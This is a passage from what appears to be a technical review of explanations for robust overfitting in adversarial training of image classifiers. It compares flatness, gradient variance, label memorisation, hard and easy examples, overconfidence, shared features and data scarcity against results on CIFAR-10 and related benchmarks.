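Even a flat solution may not be robust. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, examine how far flatness in the weights protects an individual image. In a linear model, changing the input by a small fraction has the same effect on the output as changing the weights by that fraction. If the loss barely changes when the weights move, it should therefore barely change when the input does. They extend the argument to deep networks through the last layer, which multiplies a vector of features $\phi$ by weights $w$. Their measure of sharpness for one image is

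$$\|w\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. The label does not appear in the formula, so a confident network counts as flat whether it is right or wrong. The gradient behaves quite differently, as two classes show:

| Probability of the correct class | Length of the error vector | Curvature factor $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
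| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1.40 | 0.02 |

An attack that pushes an image across the decision boundary takes it through a sharp region and into a flat one, while the error vector keeps growing. Walter and colleagues observed this in trained networks, where attacks tended to move images from sharp regions into large, flat ones in which the network was confidently wrong. They conclude that flatness around an image gives local protection but does not indicate what lies further away.

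Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found an error in the local guarantee as well. The proof assumes that training has reached a minimum of the average loss and then drops the gradient term for each image. But a zero average gradient does not make the individual gradients zero. Opazo's counterexample has three copies of the input 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, and the three gradients, −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3, add up to zero. Changing the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a label-1 example by 0.0023, more than 210 times the 0.000011 that the guarantee allows.

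The omission also matters in real networks. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, Opazo moved the features of 2,048 test images by a thousandth of their length, in the direction that raised the loss fastest. The missing gradient term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term. The corrected bound contains both. For a change $d$ in the features,

$$\text{loss increase}\le\|d\|\,\|g_\phi\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\|d\|^2,$$

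where $g_\phi$ is the gradient of that image's loss with respect to its features and $D$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. Long per-example gradients, which are common in adversarial training, therefore weaken the guarantee even at a perfectly flat minimum.

Opazo also shows that adding the same vector to the weights of every class can make Walter and colleagues' measure arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. Neither objection affects Walter and colleagues' observation that attacked images end up in flat regions. However, that observation concerns the robustness of individual images, and a network that is equally vulnerable on training and test images has no generalisation gap.

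### One explanation or two

Gradient variance and sharpness may reflect the same problem. Both tend to rise after the learning-rate cut, and the one-parameter model relates them at a given training loss. Dabouei and colleagues combined ENGM, which targets gradient variance, with AWP, which targets sharpness. On CIFAR-10, adding ENGM to AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.12 to 51.93 per cent and reduced relative robust overfitting from 4.6 to 2.7 per cent.

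If these runs are comparable with their main experiment, in which momentum SGD reached 46.77 per cent, then AWP alone added 3.35 points, ENGM alone 2.47 and the combination 5.16. The combined gain is close to the 5.82 points expected if the separate gains added up. AWP at the strength they used evidently left room for improvement, and clipping achieved some of it.

AWP and ENGM could produce additive gains even if they work through the same mechanism. For example, two regularisers that both stop a network from fitting hard images too closely could each improve accuracy if neither alone provides all the available benefit. A combined gain smaller than the sum would be equally ambiguous, because accuracy becomes harder to improve as it rises. A more informative test would be to tune the strength of AWP until it gave no further benefit and then add ENGM. Any further gain would suggest that ENGM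 does something weight perturbation cannot.

A more direct test would measure sharpness under ENGM and σ² under AWP. If ENGM narrowed the gap at a given training error without making the solution flatter, the two explanations would be distinct. Hayes and colleagues' results on linear classifiers suggest that this is possible, since tighter clipping led to solutions with higher curvature. But if AWP lowered σ² as much as it lowered sharpness, the success of either method would be poor evidence for one explanation over the other.

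## Other explanations of the gap

Gradient variance and sharpness both describe a network at its current parameters. Most rival explanations start instead from the training data: its labels, the difficulty of individual images, the features that images share, or the number of images. In several of these explanations, large gradients are a symptom of the problem rather than its cause, and in a few they play no role.

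### Memorised labels

Training labels are normally one-hot, assigning a probability of 1 to the correct class and 0 to the rest. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong and colleagues argue that such labels are unreasonable for some perturbed images. After an attack perturbs an image near the decision boundary, the network should make a cautious prediction, and it can become fully confident only by memorising the image. On this account, robust overfitting begins when the network starts to memorise such labels.

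Two of their observations fit the account but would also fit an explanation based on gradient size. PGD-AT did not overfit at small perturbation budgets, where one-hot labels are more appropriate, but small budgets also mean smaller gradients. The ranking of images by difficulty was similar across architectures and even more similar across random seeds (rank correlation 0.85), so the difficulty comes from the images and not from a single training run. But hard images also have large gradients.

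The better evidence comes from changing the target. Temporal ensembling keeps a running average $\hat p_i$ of the network's predictions on each clean training image, and penalises the prediction on the perturbed copy for straying from it:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)+w\,\big\|f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)-\hat p_i\big\|^2.$$

Here $f_\theta$ gives class probabilities, and $w$ rises to 30 during training. With two classes and a running average of 0.6 for the correct one, cross-entropy alone is lowest at a probability of 1, but cross-entropy plus the penalty is lowest at 0.61, so the label can move the prediction only slightly from the average. For an easy image with an average of 0.99, the penalty has almost no effect.

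With the same momentum SGD and the same learning rates, temporal ensembling cut the fall in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 7.72 to 0.96 points. On CIFAR-100 the fall shrank from 7.65 to 1.50 points, and on SVHN from 7.54 to 0.69. Dong and colleagues also compared it with other methods, all on a ResNet-18:

| Method | PGD accuracy, best (%) | PGD accuracy, last (%) | Fall (points) | AutoAttack accuracy, best (%) |
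|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 52.64 | 44.92 | 7.72 | 47.74 |
| Label smoothing | 53.70 | 48.90 | 4.80 | 49.02 |
| Co-teaching | 51.27 | 50.52 | 0.75 | 49.60 |
| Self-adaptive training | 53.81 | 53.31 | 0.50 | 50.21 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 54.89 | 53.80 | 1.09 | 50.42 |
| Temporal ensembling | 55.79 | 54.83 | 0.96 | 50.59 |

Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount and removed only about two-fifths of the fall. Methods that soften each label according to a network's predictions for that image removed at least 85 per cent of it, so lowering confidence uniformly is not enough. Co-teaching keeps the one-hot labels but trains two networks, each on images that the other has filtered, and it worked about as well against the late fall.

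These figures measure robust overfitting. The generalisation gap at the last checkpoint must also have narrowed by about ten points, unless temporal ensembling raised robust accuracy on the training images. That is unlikely, because its penalty limits how closely the network fits its labels.

Temporal ensembling keeps the optimizer but changes the gradients. In the two-class example, cross-entropy alone would still produce an error vector of length 0.55 at a probability of 0.61, and the penalty cancels it. Temporal ensembling therefore acts on much the same images as clipping does. Its success shows that momentum SGD can train a network with hardly any robust overfitting, which weakens the claim that the optimizer is at fault, but it doesn't show that large gradients are harmless.

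The more recent *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* tests whether the labels themselves matter. It separates "unlearnable" training images, which in its theory a network can fit only by memorising noise, from learnable ones. When the unlearnable images had random labels, the network still reached nearly 100 per cent robust accuracy on them, and its robust test accuracy followed the same path as with the correct labels, including the late fall. By contrast, random labels on an equal number of learnable images severely damaged generalisation. The harm therefore seems to come from fitting the unlearnable images at all, whether or not their labels are correct.

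### Hard examples

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) make that case directly in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They rank training images by their average adversarial loss over all of training. The hardest CIFAR-10 images by this measure look atypical of their class, and a few are ambiguous or mislabelled.

They then trained ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 images at a time. Robust test error rose late in training with a random 10,000 images, but not with the easiest 10,000. With the hardest 10,000, the networks performed little better than guessing on the test set, and neither training for 600 epochs, lowering the learning rate nor using Adam changed that. Ordinary training on the 10,000 images that were hardest for it gave useful test accuracy, so hard images can be useful for training. The results suggest that poor optimisation is not what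 makes hard images harmful, although none of the optimisers tested clips per-example gradients.

The order of learning also fits this explanation. Liu, Huang and colleagues trained on all 50,000 images and tracked the loss on groups of different difficulty. The loss fell fastest on the easiest tenth early in training and on the harder groups late in training, when robust test error also rose.

Their theory uses logistic regression on clusters of data, where easy clusters lie further from the decision boundary. For one group of test examples, the robust error is

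$$\Phi(m-\epsilon),$$

where $m$ is the group's average distance from the boundary, in units of the noise, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. Training on harder examples gives a worse boundary and so a smaller $m$. If $m$ is 1 after training on hard examples and 2 after training on easy ones, hard training costs 14 points of accuracy at $\epsilon=0$ and 34 points at $\epsilon=1$. The paper states that this cost always grows with the budget while the training data remain separable. The formula does not support that without limit: in the example the cost peaks at 38 points when $\epsilon=1.5$ and is back to 14 points at $\epsilon=3$.

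As Liu, Huang and colleagues added images in order of difficulty, the networks kept benefiting, but only with early stopping. Giving hard images less weight worked better than discarding them. One scheme weights each image by the probability $p$ that the network gives its correct class under attack, and rescales the weights in each batch to sum to 1. With two classes, and with the weights treated as constants, the size of an image's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$. Images with $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.1$ therefore contribute about equally, whereas without weights the harder one contributes about nine times as much.

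In a fast training method that reuses perturbations from one epoch to the next, this weighting narrowed the gap between robust training and test error. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.15 per cent, compared with 44.48 for the published version of the method. Replacing the labels with running averages of the predictions gave an accuracy of 51.17 per cent.

The weighting is close to one of the controls needed to interpret the ENGM results, because it reduces the influence of hard images without capping any gradient. But it does not control for step size. In the pair of images above, the weights shrink the average pull from 0.5 to 0.18 (in units of the error), so smaller steps could again explain part of the gain.

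If hard examples cause the generalisation gap, large gradients are mostly a symptom. A network trained on the same images but with smaller gradients would overfit just as much if it eventually fitted those images.

### Easy examples

*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* attributes robust overfitting to images with small adversarial loss rather than large. Yu, Han and colleagues trained networks at 8/255 and left out images according to their current adversarial loss. Robust overfitting disappeared when they left out small-loss images, but remained when they left out large-loss images starting around epoch 100.

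They then built two methods that stop the network from fitting small-loss images, defined as those with a loss below 1.5. One multiplies each such image's loss by whatever factor brings it up to 1.5. The other is a version of adversarial weight perturbation that moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the small-loss images only.

| Method | PGD accuracy, best → last (%) | AutoAttack accuracy, best → last (%) |
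|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 52.29 → 44.43 | 47.99 → 42.08 |
| Loss scaling | 56.90 → 56.87 | 28.12 → 26.93 |
| Weight perturbation | 58.48 → 57.65 | 50.70 → 50.32 |

With loss scaling, the network lost much of its robustness under AutoAttack, even though robust overfitting seems to disappear under PGD. Yu, Han and colleagues expected this weakness from earlier work on scaled losses. The result for weight perturbation is more reliable. This method improved the best checkpoint by 2.7 points under AutoAttack, and robust accuracy then fell by only 0.4 points.

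A small loss cannot cause robust overfitting by itself, which is a difficulty for the small-loss account. Weak attacks leave the training set full of small-loss images, yet Yu, Han and colleagues saw no robust overfitting with weak attacks.

### Reading clipping in the light of the conflict

The two accounts conflict less than their names suggest, because they sort images by different measures. Liu, Huang and colleagues average each image's loss over all of training, while Yu, Han and colleagues use its current loss. An image that the network misclassifies for 100 epochs and memorises in the next 50 is therefore a hard example in the first study but ends up as small-loss data in the second.

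The threshold makes the distinction even less clear, because "small-loss" includes images that the network may still get wrong. A cross-entropy loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of $e^{-1.5}$, or 22 per cent, for the correct class. On CIFAR-100 the threshold was 4.0, which corresponds to less than 2 per cent, only slightly better than the 1 per cent expected from guessing among 100 classes.

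Yu, Han and colleagues also split the small-loss data into images that already had a small loss before the learning-rate cut and images that reached it afterwards. The second group caused most of the overfitting. This finding is close to the hard-example account, in which the damage occurs as the network drives down the loss on images that it could not fit before. The remaining conflict is that removing large-loss images did not prevent overfitting. This may be partly because moderately hard images stayed in the training set, since Liu, Huang and colleagues also still needed early stopping after removing the hardest ones.

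This suggests a different explanation for the effect of ENGM, the optimizer that clips each image's gradient. Clipping reduces the influence of badly fitted images, so their loss falls more slowly. Once their loss is small, their gradients are too short to be clipped. Clipping therefore raises the relative influence of small-loss images. If these images were harmful regardless of how their loss became small, clipping should have worsened robust overfitting, but it reduced it.

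Fixed-length normalisation also slows the fall in loss on hard images, but it keeps the network fitting the easy ones. If robust overfitting worsens both when hard images reach small loss and when the network keeps fitting easy ones, these two effects offset each other, which would explain why this method hardly changed robust overfitting.

Loss scaling offers a rough check, because it lengthens short gradients and leaves long ones as they are. For a two-class image at a probability of 0.99, the factor is 149 and the length of the error vector grows from 0.014 to 2.1. A misclassified image at 0.10 keeps its length of 1.27, so the easy image now has the longer error vector. Loss scaling seriously reduced robustness under AutoAttack, though robustness did not fall much late in training. Lengthening short gradients can evidently do harm on its own, so the poor results of fixed-length normalisation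 are little evidence about whether variance matters. The comparison is loose, though, because very long gradients on easy images stop the network from settling on them, whereas moderately long ones may just make it fit them more closely.

### Overconfidence

Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, found that a network makes much more confident predictions on perturbed training images at its last checkpoint than at its best checkpoint. They measure this with "adversarial certainty", the variance of the logits across classes for one perturbed image, averaged over the images. For example, ten logits of which one is 2 and the rest are 0 have a variance of 0.36, and doubling them all quadruples it. This variance is unrelated to σ², which measures how much the gradients of different images differ.

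At each update, their training method first moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers adversarial certainty. It then generates the perturbed images with the new weights and takes an ordinary training step from there.

On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's best robust accuracy under PGD from 49.23 to 52.20 per cent and its final-checkpoint accuracy from 41.51 to 45.55 per cent. The fall between the two checkpoints shrank only from 7.72 to 6.65 points. With a larger Wide ResNet, it shrank from 8.06 to 5.91 points. Reducing certainty made the networks more robust throughout but left most of the robust overfitting in place, so overconfidence is at best a partial cause of the late decline. When Zhang and colleagues trained an overfitted network for one more epoch with ever larger certainty-reducing steps, its robustness improved at first and then deteriorated.

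A less certain network has longer error vectors on the images it classifies correctly. With two classes, lowering the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.80 makes the error vector twenty times as long. If the method works as intended, it improves robustness while lengthening many gradients, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large gradients are harmful in themselves. Zhang and colleagues did not measure gradients, so this is an inference from the loss function.

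Adversarial weight perturbation was also found to lower adversarial certainty, although it was designed to find flat solutions. Sharpness and overconfidence may therefore be hard to tell apart in practice.

### Features that classes share

Wei and colleagues propose that a network in adversarial training first learns cross-class features, which several classes share, and later drops them because doing so further reduces an already small training loss. For example, cars and trucks both have wheels, so a network that relies on wheels raises its score for "truck" whenever it is shown a car, and a one-hot label penalises that. But wheels also help to distinguish a car from a frog, even under attack.

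To measure this, they multiply each output of the network's last feature layer by its weight for a given class, average the results over perturbed test images of that class, and compare the classes by cosine similarity. The sum of the positive similarities over all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes was 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the last. The average per pair fell from about 0.28 at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the last. With distillation, which gives the network softer labels from a teacher, the best and last checkpoints hardly differed. A vision transformer showed the same loss of similarity as the convolutional network.

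A small model by Wei and colleagues explains why training would discard something useful. There are three classes. Each has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the others, and every active feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier gives weight $w_1$ to the classes' own features and $w_2$ to the shared ones. Under attack, the correct class leads a given rival by $(w_1+w_2)(\mu-2\epsilon)$ on average, with noise of size $\sigma\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$. The ratio of lead to noise is

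$$\frac{w_1+w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}}\cdot\frac{\mu-2\epsilon}{\sigma},$$

which is largest when the two weights are equal, and then 1.41 times as large as with $w_2=0$.

The training loss in the model is the average lead of the strongest rival, and there the shared features carry an extra cost because the noise in them helps whichever rival happens to be luckier. Working this out, training keeps the shared features only if

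$$\epsilon<\frac12\Big(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\Big),$$

while the classes' own features survive up to $\epsilon=\mu/2$. With $\mu=\sigma=1$ the limits are 0.22 and 0.5. At a budget of 0.25, training sets $w_2$ to zero and confuses the correct class with a given rival 31 per cent of the time, although equal weights would lower that to 24 per cent.

The model has no finite training set, so its accuracy falls equally on old and new data. It can explain why robust test accuracy falls, but not why a gap opens. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that explaining the gap also requires memorisation. The similarity scores are only correlational evidence, because a network that becomes more confident for any reason may end up with more distinct classes.

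Robust accuracy fell by 5.3 points at ε = 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255, which complicates the usual claim that robust overfitting grows with ε. Wei and colleagues attribute the smaller falls at larger ε to there being fewer shared features to lose, because similarity peaked at only 17.5 at 16/255. The best accuracy was also lower at larger ε, and the fall was a roughly constant share of it, at 11, 12 and 10 per cent.

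This account does not involve gradients, although shared features could contribute to gradient variance. For example, the gradients from images of cars and trucks push the weights on wheel features in opposite directions.

### Perturbed images that become harder to learn

Tian's thesis, discussed with the stability bounds, found that the images perturbed during adversarial training become harder for new networks to learn from. *On Robust Overfitting* (Tian and Mao, 2023) had already measured this difficulty, perturbing the test images in the same way as the training images.

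On CIFAR-10, the new networks' test error rose from 3.6 per cent for images from around epoch 80 to 23.89 per cent for images from around epoch 120. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19 to 48.99 per cent over the same period. On MNIST, where adversarial training did not overfit, the error stayed low. When Tian and Mao varied the strength of weight decay, settings with a wider robust gap also produced images that were harder to learn from.

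They trace the difficulty to local dispersion, the expected squared distance between the perturbed versions of two random points close to the same image. If an attack sends near-identical images to very different places, fitting one tells a network little about the other. For a loss that changes at most β times as fast as its input, $n$ training images and $d$ input values, the part of their bound on the new network's gap that depends on the perturbations is

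$$\frac{2\beta}{\sqrt n}\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\gamma]}+\epsilon\sqrt d\Big),$$

where γ is the local dispersion. Dispersion did rise during training, together with the new networks' test error. Two perturbed versions of an image can be at most $2\epsilon\sqrt d$ apart, however, so dispersion can at most triple this expression. The test error rose more than sixfold, so either β grew as well or something else contributed.

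The perturbations also shrank on average while their directions spread out, so the added difficulty does not come from larger perturbations. This agrees with the later finding that an attack smoother than sign-based PGD leaves a smaller gap.

Cause and effect are difficult to separate here. Tian and Mao suspect that the network's decision boundary becomes more complicated as the network memorises its training images, and that this causes the dispersion. Overfitting would then make the data harder, and the harder data would make overfitting worse. Either way, the new networks generalised badly without any gradient jumps.

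### Too few images

Robust classification may simply need more data. *Does Order Matter* summarises theoretical results showing this even for simple models of the data. It adds that bounds on robust generalisation unavoidably depend on the input dimension unless the data have further structure.

To see why, suppose that an example has 100,000 input values, each equal to 0.1 times the label (±1) plus standard normal noise. The classifier's weights are the average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. An attacker may change each value by 0.05, which lowers the score of the correct class by 0.05 times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

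With a single training example, a new clean example scores about 1,000, give or take 320, so the clean test error is 0.1 per cent. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of 0.80, and the attack lowers the score by about 4,000, which raises the robust test error to 100 per cent. The training example scores about 101,000, so it is still classified correctly under attack, and the robust gap is 100 points. With 100 training examples, most of the noise averages out, the attack lowers the score by only about 580, and the gap vanishes.

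This classifier needs no optimiser, so neither gradient norm nor gradient variance can have caused its gap. Deep networks are much more complicated, but the example shows that a shortage of data alone can cause a very large robust generalisation gap.

Experiments also show that more data help. Liu, Huang and colleagues took an adversarially trained Wide ResNet with 52.01 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it with additional images. Five epochs of ordinary PGD-AT raised its accuracy to 55.49 per cent. With the weighting described above and a TRADES-like penalty, it reached 56.99 per cent, so treating hard images gently still helped when more images were available.

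The need for more data explains the size of the gap better than its timing, because the number of training images is the same before and after the learning rate falls.

### Variance of predictions

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021) study the variance of predictions in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*. They train networks on different halves of the training set and measure how much the networks' predictions for the same test image differ. This is different from gradient variance, because networks that made the same predictions for every image would have no prediction variance but could still have very large gradient variance. Bias is the error of the average prediction. For example, if two networks assign the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.04. The squared bias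 and variance add up to the average squared error, 0.13.

For clean test images, bias grew steadily with the perturbation budget and accounted for most of the error. Variance rose to a single peak and then fell. The peak came near the budget at which networks could no longer fit all their perturbed training images, defined in the study as a robust training error of 2 per cent.

This curve rules out the popular two-dimensional picture in which adversarial training draws a jagged boundary around small boxes, one for each training image. In that picture, variance only increases with the budget. The same construction in 20 dimensions produces a peak, so the mismatch comes from using two dimensions rather than from the boxes. Adding random noise to the images once, before training, produces no peak, but adding fresh noise to every batch does. The peak also appears in logistic regression, so it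 does not depend on deep networks or their gradient jumps.

The curve also weakens the idea that growing gradient noise leads networks to increasingly different solutions, since their predictions should then disagree more as the budget grows. The test is indirect, because Dabouei and colleagues measured σ² only up to 10/255 and Yu, Yang and colleagues decompose mainly the clean error. Stopping at epoch 100 lowered the variance and slightly raised the bias, which suggests that late training makes networks more dependent on the particular images they saw. Additional unlabelled data reduced both bias and variance for clean and perturbed images.

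### The explanations against four facts

The table shows whether each explanation predicts four facts about robust overfitting: it usually starts after a learning-rate cut, grows with the budget up to about 8/255, is milder with softer labels, and is milder with per-example clipping. "Yes" means the explanation predicts the fact, "no" means it predicts something else, and "open" means it makes no clear prediction.

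| Explanation | Starts after the cut | Grows with ε | Softer labels help | Clipping helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, variable gradients | No: noise in the updates falls | Yes | Open: depends on whether gradients shrink | Yes |
| Sharpness | Yes: small steps allow sharper solutions | Yes, with cross-entropy | Open: smoothing flattened the loss but not the gap | Open: sharpness under clipping is unknown |
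| Memorised labels | Yes: small steps allow a closer fit | Yes: one-hot labels suit fewer images | Yes | Yes: hard images pull less |
| Hard examples | Yes: the network fits them last | Yes | Yes: hard images get easier targets | Yes: hard images pull less |
| Small-loss data | Yes: more images reach a small loss | No: weak attacks leave more such images | Yes: the network stops short of a close fit | No, unless clipping delays their arrival |
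| Overconfidence | Yes: certainty rises late | Open: strong attacks also lower confidence | Yes | Open |
| Loss of shared features | Yes: it begins once the loss is small | Yes, and less above 8/255 | Yes | Open |
| Harder perturbed data | Yes: the difficulty rises at that point | Open: other budgets need testing | Open | Open |
| Too few images | No: the number of images is constant | Yes | Open | Open |
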